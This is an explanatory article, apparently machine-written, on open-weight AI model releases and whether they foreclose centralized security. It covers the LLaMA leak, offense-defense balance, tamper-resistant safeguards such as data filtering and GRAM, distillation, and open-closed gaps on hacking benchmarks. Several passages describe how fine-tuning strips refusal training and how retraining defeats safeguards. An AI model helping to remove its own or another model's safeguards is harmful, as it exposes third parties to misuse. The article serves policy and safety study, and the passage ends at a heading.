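# Open-weight AI releases and whether they rule out centralized security

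## What an open-weight release is, and the argument that it settles how the world is protected

An open-weight release is the publication of all of a trained AI model's weights for anyone to download. The weights are numbers that set the strength of the connections between nodes in a neural network, and together they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training adjusts them repeatedly against examples. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights were released in November 2026, has roughly three trillion of them, going by the "3T-class" label in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing, but developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries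 and international organizations.

Some people argue that publishing the weights of a sufficiently capable model commits the world to a particular way of protecting itself before anyone knows whether that way is safe. Under this approach, no central authority would be able to keep dangerous capability out of reach. Much of the argument depends on exactly what people gain by downloading the weights and what the developer loses.

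### What a download allows

Most people use AI through closed models, which are available only through the developer's service. Customers send requests over the internet, through an app or an API (a channel that lets other programs send requests), and receive answers but never the weights. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use, such as Google's Flamingo, to models whose weights, training data and code are all free to use. Open-weight models begin at the fifth level. The fourth level includes services, such as the one OpenAI offered for GPT-5, that let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) without receiving its weights.

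A person with the weights can also run the model on their own hardware with no internet connection, which matters to a hospital whose records may not leave the building. They can fine-tune it for a language that no large vendor supports, or keep the same version running for ten years, even if its developer discontinues it. They can study its internals, which some research into how models work requires.

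They can remove its safeguards too. A model refuses to help with a crime largely because its developer trained it to refuse, and that training is stored in the same numbers as everything else, so further training can remove it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a small number of harmful examples can be enough to do this. Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, wrote the framework together.

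Serving and fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk to concentrate among well-resourced actors. But once one professional team has stripped the safeguards and posted the altered copy, people who could never have made the change themselves can download it.

Suppose a customer of a closed service asks for help breaking into a hospital's network. A filter on incoming requests may block the message, and another may catch the answer. If the customer keeps trying, the provider can spot the pattern in its logs and close the account. When somebody finds a phrasing that gets past the filters, the provider can fix the flaw for every user at once, and if the problem is serious enough it can withdraw the model. These steps all depend on the request passing through computers that the provider controls. A downloaded model runs on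 somebody else's computers, so the developer cannot see the request, has no account to close, and can update the model only for people who choose to install the update.

Hosted and open-weight models differ less sharply in practice. Tse and colleagues concede that customers can also use fine-tuning services to override the guardrails of hosted models, and that providers see little of what people eventually do with the answers. Developers can also take precautions before an open release. Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that Moonshot AI cut hacking data before publishing the model's weights. Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first, then widened access, and published the full weights last.

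### Open weights, open source, and the releases so far

Companies and journalists often call these models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. In software, the term means that anyone may read, change and redistribute the code for any purpose. The equivalent for AI would include the training data and training code, so that outsiders could study how the model was made and try to rebuild it. A few groups publish all of that. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists EleutherAI's Pythia and the OLMo family, which he helped to build. But none of the sixteen notable releases compared in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of training data asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

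Licenses also vary. DeepSeek's and Qwen's allow nearly any use of their models, while Kimi K3's requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million. Such conditions may not stop people who intend harm. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the license forbade it, and concludes that possession of the weights matters more for governance than the license terms.

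The modern run of open-weight releases began in February 2023 with Meta's LLaMA, whose weights soon leaked beyond the researchers Meta had approved. Llama 3 followed in April 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests, and Alibaba released its Qwen3 family that April. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. The pace picked up again in 2026. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) dates Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 to July 16 and GLM-5.3 to August 18.

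Stronger open models have appeared since. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on October 23. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that no open or soon-to-be-open model had scored so high relative to the frontier, the most capable models at the time. It ranked second to Claude Opus 5.5 on a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot then published the weights on the hosting site Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). On December 1, Amazon (2026) released Ergo, which beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on Amazon's private set of tasks but trailed it on several public tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) still ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open models on December 3, at a level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier.

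### Two kinds of security

Centralized security relies on one body, or a few acting together, to withhold dangerous capability or police its use. At an airport checkpoint, for example, one agency screens every passenger, and passengers do not bring their own weapons in case it misses something. Pluralistic security relies on many independent actors who have the means to defend themselves and each other, as on a street where each household buys its own locks and neighbors watch each other's homes.

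Most societies mix the two. In a centralized arrangement for AI, a government or a handful of companies might share the best hacking model only with defenders they had vetted. In a pluralistic one, every bank, hospital and volunteer software project could run such a model to find its own weak spots before criminals did.

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, an online essay, argues for centralization on the grounds that advanced AI may let people build cheap weapons that nobody can defend against. If so, the only remedy is to limit who gets the AI, which requires an authority strong enough to enforce the limit. The author imagines the United States and China doing this together, perhaps by commandeering the whole AI supply chain, and thinks most people might live well enough under that arrangement.

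Others find that prospect worse than the danger. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), published after Anthropic's Mythos model had pushed American policy toward tighter control, warns that export controls and gated releases could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies. They could also draw money away from repairing the weak computer systems that make AI-enabled attacks so damaging. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has defended openness as a balance of power, with an exemption for biological threats. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, a critic argues that this exemption suggests the strategy is not very reliable for other threats either.

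Much of this disagreement is about the offense-defense balance, which compares how much harm attackers can do for a given effort with what it takes to prevent that harm. For example, the balance favors a bicycle's owner if a thief needs half an hour of noisy work to break a $40 lock, but it favors the thief if a $20 cutter opens the lock in ten seconds.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of release decisions, expresses the balance as a ratio, ω = α/β, where α is the harm an adversary adds with one more unit of capability and β is the harm a defender removes with one more unit. If nothing else changes, giving both sides the same increase makes the world more dangerous when ω is above one and safer when it is below one.

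There is no reason to expect ω to have the same value for everything. The forum post *Some thoughts on open-source AI* starts from a strong presumption in favor of openness but raises the long-term concern that people can keep hardening their infrastructure while human bodies remain about as vulnerable as they are now. The way a developer releases a model also affects the balance, according to *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024), because open release speeds up misuse and controlled release can slow beneficial adoption.

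### The argument in six premises

The argument is that open-weight releases *foreclose* centralized security, which means making it unavailable later, or so burdensome that nobody would choose it. The essay on offense-dominant weapons makes a version of this argument. It claims that the more AI spreads early on, the more invasive and less effective any later enforcement becomes. The steps of the argument are as follows.

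1. A release cannot be undone. A company can open a closed model whenever it likes, but nobody can close an open one, because copies sit on machines that the developer has no way to find. This would be false if someone could reach and disable nearly every copy, or if the weights stopped working without the developer's continued cooperation.

2. A release spreads capability that would otherwise have stayed contained, in the hands of developers who can refuse a request. The premise fails if other people would have had the same capability at about the same time anyway, whether by training their own model, stealing a closed one, or training a cheaper model on a closed one's answers.

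3. Centralized security needs that containment, since a central body cannot withhold what everybody already has. For this to be wrong, the body would need some other lever that still works when attackers hold the model, such as control over the chips that run it at scale or over the firms that make DNA to order.

4. So a release forecloses centralized security. This would not follow if late and partial control were good enough. A commentary in Tech Policy Press makes that case: ordinary companies get open models from hosting sites or run them on rented cloud servers, and an American ban could reach both. Nor would it follow if giving away this year's model left next year's, more dangerous one under control.

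5. It does so before anyone knows the long-run offense-defense balance. Good evidence about which side gains in the end, at least for the worst kinds of attack, would make this false.

6. Single firms make the decision. As Özcan and colleagues observe, one company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to release. The premise would be false if a firm needed someone else's permission, or if so many rivals stood ready to publish an equivalent that no one firm's choice changed the outcome.

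This argument doesn't depend on centralized security being the better arrangement. Someone could accept that releases rule it out and be glad. One commenter on the essay about offense-dominant weapons comes close to that position, arguing that firearms gave ordinary people political influence because a peasant could learn to shoot a knight, and that cheap means of attack would also protect the public from its rulers in the future. The commenter sees a world in which only governments and large firms can threaten anyone as the disaster to avoid.

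Someone can also agree that open weights escape central control and deny that this settles much. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes such models as "outside centralized control" by design. Its author doubts that they are sustainable in the long term, but he stays neutral and would let them continue for now. He expects governments to ban them in a panic after the first serious AI-assisted attack, well before the damage becomes catastrophic. His position assumes that a ban would still help at that point.

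## Why a release cannot be recalled, and what can still change

The claim that a release cannot be undone could mean that copies of the weights will continue to exist whatever anyone does, or that people will always be able to get a copy and run it. It could also mean that the model will stay as dangerous as it was on release day, or that people come to expect open models, so a company or government that wanted to stop publishing them would meet strong resistance.

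Copies of a released model almost certainly exist. Z.AI's Hugging Face page for its latest large model, *GLM-5.3*, showed 410,074 downloads in one month and listed 37 compressed versions of the weights. Another developer, Unsloth, had posted a compressed version, *GLM-5.3 GGUF*, by early September 2026. To recall the model, somebody would have to find every copy, including any on offline machines. Access, danger and expectations can still change over time, and people can influence them.

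### The LLaMA leak

On February 24, 2023, Meta began offering LLaMA, a set of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access and agreed to a noncommercial license. A week later, somebody posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan, according to the news account *Runaway LLaMA*. The link was for BitTorrent, a system in which people who have a file send pieces of it directly to others who want it, so there is no central server to shut down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that the leak made LLaMA the most powerful language model available to the public.

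Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, described the next few hours to The Verge. He had started the BitTorrent download but didn't want to wait the 16 hours it would take. Among the files that had already arrived, he found a working link to Meta's own server, which the leaker had included by accident. He told everyone about it, and Meta shut the link off within two hours. It took Presser 90 minutes to put a complete copy on a storage service that charges nothing for downloads and point his download script to it. He assumed thousands of people got the model this way.

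Meta also used copyright law. On March 20, a firm acting for Meta (2023) asked GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to take down Presser's repository. GitHub applied the request to the original and other users' copies of it, 403 repositories in total. This could remove directions to the weights, but it didn't stop sharing over BitTorrent or delete the copies people had already downloaded.

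The weights stayed easy to find. In early 2025 Hugging Face was still hosting huggyllama's *llama-7b*, a copy of the smallest model, with 193,615 downloads in the previous month. In mid-2026 the monthly figure was 189,033. The model's page includes a request that people use the files only if Meta has granted them access. These counts may include many automated downloads, so they don't measure how many people use the model.

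The leak is good evidence that copies of a released model survive, but weaker evidence that access to them can't be restricted. Meta had little reason to keep hunting for copies of LLaMA, since it openly released Llama 3 a year later, and no government tried to suppress the model. A copy is available on the world's best-known model-hosting site, probably because nobody insisted on its removal. A determined government could have made LLaMA much harder to get. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, halting downloads can slow a model's spread even though it cannot reverse the release.

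However, slower spread may not stop the most dangerous users. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the leak had put LLaMA in the worst possible position, because most of the public still had fairly limited access while any malicious actor who went looking for it could get it.

### Why the choice runs one way

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the open-weight models it released that August. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month, and that there is no reliable way to stop them from using and sharing existing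 copies.

Tse and colleagues describe open release as one-directional for this reason. A developer that waits can still choose to release later, although in the meantime people go without whatever the open model would have let them do. Z.AI accepted the loss of that choice when it announced GLM-5.3, acknowledging that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

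Withdrawing a closed model can also do permanent damage, mostly to its users. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.5 in October 2025. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counted 172 biomedical papers that cited the model. A third of them came out after it was retired, when readers could no longer rerun the work. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), a collection of machine-written text for linguists, has no sample from the original GPT-3 and describes that model as "probably lost forever". Researchers can avoid this problem by storing their own copy of an open-weight model, as *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) recommends.

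But OpenAI may well still have the GPT-3 weights, in which case it could restore access to the model at any time. After an open release, no single owner can decide for everyone else whether the model stays available.

Because a release cannot be recalled, much depends on what the developer does before publishing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls this problem the "irreversibility dilemma". It would be easier to manage if developers could find out before release everything a model might do.

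### Capability that nobody has measured yet

For several days, LLaMA's first users posted poor results online, and the consensus was that the model was bad. It took one user, shawwn, a few hours to trace the problem to the settings in Meta's sample code, which made the output too random and let the model repeat itself endlessly, and to change them. He then found the same weights far more impressive. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that week that such models had "broadly unknown capabilities", so distributing them widely raised the chance that somebody would discover a dangerous capability.

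GLM-5.3 is an example of how large the unmeasured part can be. Z.AI released its predecessor, GLM-5.2, in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Both use the same base model, the product of the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 came entirely from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to carry out tasks.

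From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, the score on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning real software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.2 completed 39 of 869 tasks within six hours, and GLM-5.3 completed 130. Z.AI wrote on the *GLM-5.3* page that cyber capability had developed "faster than we expected".

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains how Z.AI improved the model. The company gave it tasks in a larger and more varied set of simulated workplaces and rewarded it for completing them. Z.AI's developers couldn't build enough of these workplaces, so the company had AI agents build some too. Some of the rewards were for finding security flaws, and Z.AI expected the model to get better at that, but it did not set out to more than double the model's score at exploiting them.

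Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June already had a model that further training could bring to about GLM-5.3's level, though probably nobody knew it. That training took skilled engineers, many simulated workplaces and a lot of chips, so most people could not have done it, but another AI company or a government might have. Once one group trains such a model and publishes it, everyone else can download it, as they can with GLM-5.3.

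Before releasing a model, developers could look for hidden capability by retraining it as an attacker would and testing the result. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing this. Even a thorough test can only use the training methods that exist at the time.

A commenter on an AI safety forum concludes that people should judge a release by what others may later be able to draw out of it. The commenter's example is the largest Llama 3 model, which Meta published in July 2024. In February 2025, researchers released 1,000 worked examples of reasoning. The commenter argues that anyone could use these to cheaply turn the Llama model into one that reasons at length before it answers, which nobody knew how to do when Meta published the model.

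Current test scores would not show this. The commenter would instead look at the computing power used to train a model and at its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. Another participant replied that policymakers would never adopt perplexity, and that a limit on training compute would come too late for models already in circulation.

By the commenter's measure, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are about equally serious releases because they share a base. That measure seems right for describing what became permanently available in June, but it would not have helped a hospital's security team in July, which needed to know what attackers could do that month. A government deciding whether to permit a release and a defender deciding what to fix first probably need different measures.

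### How an old model loses its danger

Later training can make a published model more dangerous, but other changes can make it less so.

Newer models replace a released one. LLaMA was the best model the public could get in March 2023, but an attacker today has little reason to choose it over Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is also free to download. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk about the releases of 2025, Casper said that a new open model tended to lead for only a few weeks. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a developer who regrets a release could speed up the shift to newer models by pulling the model and offering a safer replacement. That should persuade people who just want a good model, but someone who wants the harmful capability has no reason to switch.

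A model can remain dangerous after it becomes obsolete. If an old model could guide someone through making a dangerous pathogen, it could still do so after a newer model explained the process better. The danger falls when the target changes. Once a software project fixes a flaw and its users install the fix, old models can no longer exploit that flaw, although they may still find others. Making human bodies resistant to a pathogen is much harder than patching software, so an irreversible release is more worrying for biology than for hacking, if the model is good at both.

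Hardware is another limit, and a central body might still be able to intervene there. Presser pointed out that the largest LLaMA model could run on a single data-center chip that cost about $2 an hour to rent. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which fill about 750 gigabytes of memory even at one byte each, so it takes ten 80-gigabyte chips just to hold them. Compressed versions need less memory, usually with some loss of quality, and chips get cheaper. The cost of running a model matters more for some attacks than others. A criminal who wants thousands of copies probing networks around the clock needs a lot of chips, but someone who wants instructions and some help with laboratory mistakes needs very little computing power.

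### Putting safeguards in the weights

Some researchers are trying to make models that would be less dangerous to publish. A filter outside the model doesn't help, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out. The safeguard has to be part of the weights and tamper-resistant, meaning difficult to remove.

Safeguards that developers add after the main training have mostly failed to withstand further training. Casper and colleagues found that it could undo the leading methods within dozens of steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Developers of such defenses often report resistance to thousands of training examples, but in independent tests the best defenses lasted only several hundred steps. Those that lasted longer tended to make the model worse at other tasks.

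Filtering the training data works better, because the model never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), a collaboration between EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

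The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words), according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute says this is more than ten times the resistance of defenses added after training, without a significant loss of performance.

That is a big improvement on a very low starting point. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, warn that even thousands of training steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding the right training text may be harder than paying for the computing, but nobody has established how much harder. The filter also removed many harmless documents. A model trained on no text about a threat can still answer questions about it if the user supplies a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer.

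Filtering doesn't work against every danger, either. It seems to work when developers remove a whole scientific field from the training data, but it has done little about general tendencies such as toxic language. OpenAI's filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss. Hacking may be especially difficult to filter out because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. GLM-5.3 became better at exploiting flaws as Z.AI trained it on realistic software work, so removing documents about hacking might not have prevented that improvement.

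Another drawback is that filtering takes the knowledge away from everyone. A vaccine laboratory may need the virology that a developer removed, and the developer would have to train a second model to supply it. To avoid this, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose GRAM in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a method for training one model with parts that the developer can take out. Most of the researchers work at AE Studio, and two are at Anthropic.

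A language model consists of many layers, and each contains a block of ordinary processing. GRAM adds several smaller modules beside that block, one for each sensitive subject. The output of the layer is

h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where h_in is the input to the layer, E₁ is the main block, and E₂, E₃ and so on are the modules. Each mᵢ is 1 if that part is switched on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1.

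For each batch of virology text, training switches on the main block and the virology module. It always adjusts the virology module but adjusts the rest of the model only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so virology knowledge tends to collect in the module. On general text, training sometimes switches on a module at random so that the model learns to work well with or without it. Afterwards, the developer can switch off the virology module by setting its m to zero. For an open release, the developer could delete the module and keep the complete model for vetted laboratories.

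Roland and colleagues measured what remained by comparing each model with an ordinary one trained on all the data. A score of 0.6 on a subject means the model predicts text on that subject as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. They first tried a small model on children's stories, with a few story topics as the sensitive subjects. GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it was supposed to keep, compared with 0.96 for separately filtered models. On one topic it was supposed to lose, "A Deadline or Time Limit", GRAM scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for filtering.

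They then trained a model with 800 million parameters on real text, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM roughly matched filtering with a fifth of the total training compute, because filtering required five separate models. When only half the training data had labels identifying its subject, GRAM did better than filtering, scoring 0.60 on the removed subjects against filtering's 0.85 (lower is better). Missing labels would be common in practice, since nobody can label the whole internet correctly. The separation also grew as the models got larger, up to 5 billion parameters.

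These results don't yet show that GRAM could protect a frontier release. Roland and colleagues tested whether an attacker could restore a missing subject with about half a million tokens of text, roughly a six-hundredth of the amount used against the *Deep Ignorance* models. They expect that someone with much more text or computing power would recover part of the subject. They did not test whether the separation survives post-training, the stage that changed GLM-5.3 so much. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also about 600 times larger than their largest model.

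GRAM has to be built in from the start of training, but *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes REX, a method for models that already exist. REX moves hazardous knowledge into new components, which the developer removes before release. A light clean-up then targets any hazardous knowledge left in the rest of the model. The clean-up is necessary because dangerous and ordinary knowledge share many of the same weights.

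### Whether openness becomes an expectation

Developers decide separately whether to release each new model, even if copies of earlier ones are permanent. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) warns organizations that build on open-weight models that the developer might keep its next version private or attach stricter terms.

Developers have already changed how they release open-weight models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) tracked popular models on Hugging Face and found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. More developers also required users to accept conditions or give information about themselves before downloading, and more wrote their own restrictive licenses. The timing of releases has begun to change too. Z.AI planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks.

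Expectations of further open releases can still make it hard to change course. A company that has built its products on a series of open models has a reason to lobby against restrictions, and so do researchers who need access to weights. After the LLaMA leak, two senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023). They criticized Meta for a release that would "always be available to bad actors", but they also wrote that open models could help outsiders find and fix flaws and keep a few firms from dominating the field. A government that restricted future releases would give up some of those benefits, and every model already published would still be in circulation.

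## How fast capability spreads, with and without open releases

The argument's second premise is that, without open weights, dangerous capability would stay with a few developers who can refuse a request. This matters because a permanent release changes little if everyone would soon have had the same capability anyway.

Capability can spread beyond its first developer in five ways. The developer can publish its model's weights. A rival can train its own model on the first model's answers, a method known as distillation. A rival can also work out the methods for itself and train a comparable model. Somebody can steal the weights. Finally, training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year, so people who could not afford it at first can do it later.

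All of these except publication would continue if every developer kept its weights private. But for now they mostly bring capability to companies and governments that can train or steal large models, while an open release brings it to nearly everyone at once.

### Copying without the weights

A company needs only one or more accounts to distill a closed model. It sends the model many tasks, stores the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions.

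In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Resellers supplied many of the accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned.

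These figures come from a competitor and measure how much the companies took, not how much their models improved. The evidence about particular models is also disputed. Researchers saw no evidence for American claims that Moonshot had used distillation to build Kimi K3, and some pointed to the model's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). By late November, OpenAI and Anthropic were shutting Moonshot out, and it had reportedly started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). If that is right, one company can't do much to stop distillation while its rivals sell comparable models.

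Nobody knows exactly how much distillation helps. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the research group Epoch AI guessed from scattered evidence that it lets a company reach similar broad ability with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. The tenfold figure matters because Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined.

Some abilities transfer better than others. A 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, trained on the answers of DeepSeek's R1, scored 94.3% on a set of mathematics problems, close to R1's 97.3%. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 62.1% and R1 scored 71.5%. The smallest model in the experiment scored 33.8% on the science questions.

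That experiment started from a model whose weights were already public. Without open weights, distillation would still help a company that trains its own models, but a criminal group would have no model to train. A developer can also keep its best model away from distillers by limiting access to it, as Anthropic did when it offered Mythos Preview only to selected organizations.

Companies can also catch up by learning how a rival's model works. Researchers change jobs and talk to each other, and knowing that something is possible encourages others to try it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI notes that even a company that learned the method on release day might need three months to train its own version,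 while the leaders kept improving.

Theft could be faster, since a thief gets the finished model, possibly before it is announced. LLaMA leaked to the public within about a week of its announcement. But a government that stole a frontier model would have good reason to keep it secret, so the capability might spread to only one more actor.

### Why old capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

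Falling training costs are harder for any company to block. Training a program to recognize the objects in a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) uses this example to introduce a model of how cheaper training affects the distribution of AI.

A one-line version of their model is

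P = f(I × h × a)

where P is the performance of the trained model, I is the money spent on computing, h is the number of operations a dollar buys, and a is how efficiently the training method uses each operation. Better chips raise h and better algorithms raise a. Either improvement has two results. People can reach the same P with a smaller I, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. And anyone who keeps spending the same I gets a higher P, which they call the performance effect.

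Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that only the biggest spenders can afford to train. A few years later, mid-sized companies can train a model with that ability, and later still so can academic groups and individuals. By then the biggest spenders have better models, so a particular ability can become common while they keep their lead.

Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that AI chip performance per dollar doubles about every two years. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites an estimate that language model algorithms double in efficiency every 8.4 months. Together these would cut the cost of training to a fixed level of ability by a factor of about 3.8 each year. A model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $26 million a year later and $1 million after roughly three and a half years. The algorithm estimate has an uncertainty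 range of 5.3 to 13 months, so the fall to $1 million could take about 2.4 to 4.7 years.

That range covers only the final training run, but most of the computing that AI companies pay for goes to experiments. Small groups may also miss out on some of the gains, because Epoch AI found that certain improvements to algorithms help only at large scale. If the leaders stopped publishing their methods, *a* would rise more slowly for everyone else.

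The leaders' advantage could also shrink because, once a model is good enough at a task, further improvement may be worth very little, and cheaper models catch up. A brief from MIT IDE (2026) predicts that this will happen broadly, with models trained on modest budgets approaching the best ones as each additional dollar of computing buys less. Pilz and colleagues say it could happen, depending on the task, but they expect small leads to keep their value where people compete directly, as in financial trading. Hacking may be similar, since an attacker has to beat the defender's current software.

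In this model, an open release means that someone who would have had to wait years to train an AI system gets it on the same day as the mid-sized company. Pilz and colleagues therefore advise leading developers not to publish the weights of advanced models and to give access to responsible researchers instead.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The open-closed gap is the time between a capability first appearing in a closed model and first appearing in an open-weight one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of this gap for hacking in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The estimate is 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

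Some of the evidence comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as reverse-engineering a program or breaking into a website. They range in difficulty from tasks suited to a data analyst who knows little about security to tasks suited to a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

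AISI also ran the models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. On a range called "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to a company network of about 20 machines and must complete a 32-step attack. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for hacking.

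AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence, since it has only a few of them. A model that gets stuck may lack the hacking skill for one step or may be bad at following a long plan. The ranges also have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

The open models were much cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, which might make up for some of its weakness. On narrow tasks that both models being compared always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Actual costs depend on where someone runs the model.

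American government testers came to similar conclusions about GLM-5.2. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combined results from several tests into a single scale of ability and looked for the nearest closed model. The nearest match for hacking was Opus 4.6, but for overall ability it was GPT-5.2, which is two months older than Opus 4.6.

Epoch AI uses indexes that combine many tests in much the same way. Its findings on *Open-weight models* include an estimate for hacking from October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the best open model. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives its latest estimate for general ability.

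| Source | What the tests covered | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General ability | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |

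The British and American institutes also tested Kimi K3 together, a week after Moonshot launched it. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 and far behind the best American models, but didn't give the gap in months. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

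Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, which tests how well models turn known software flaws into working attacks. The most serious result is running arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, while the best models achieved it in 20 on average. The institutes had to base Kimi K3's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone, so that score is very uncertain.

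### Why the estimates differ

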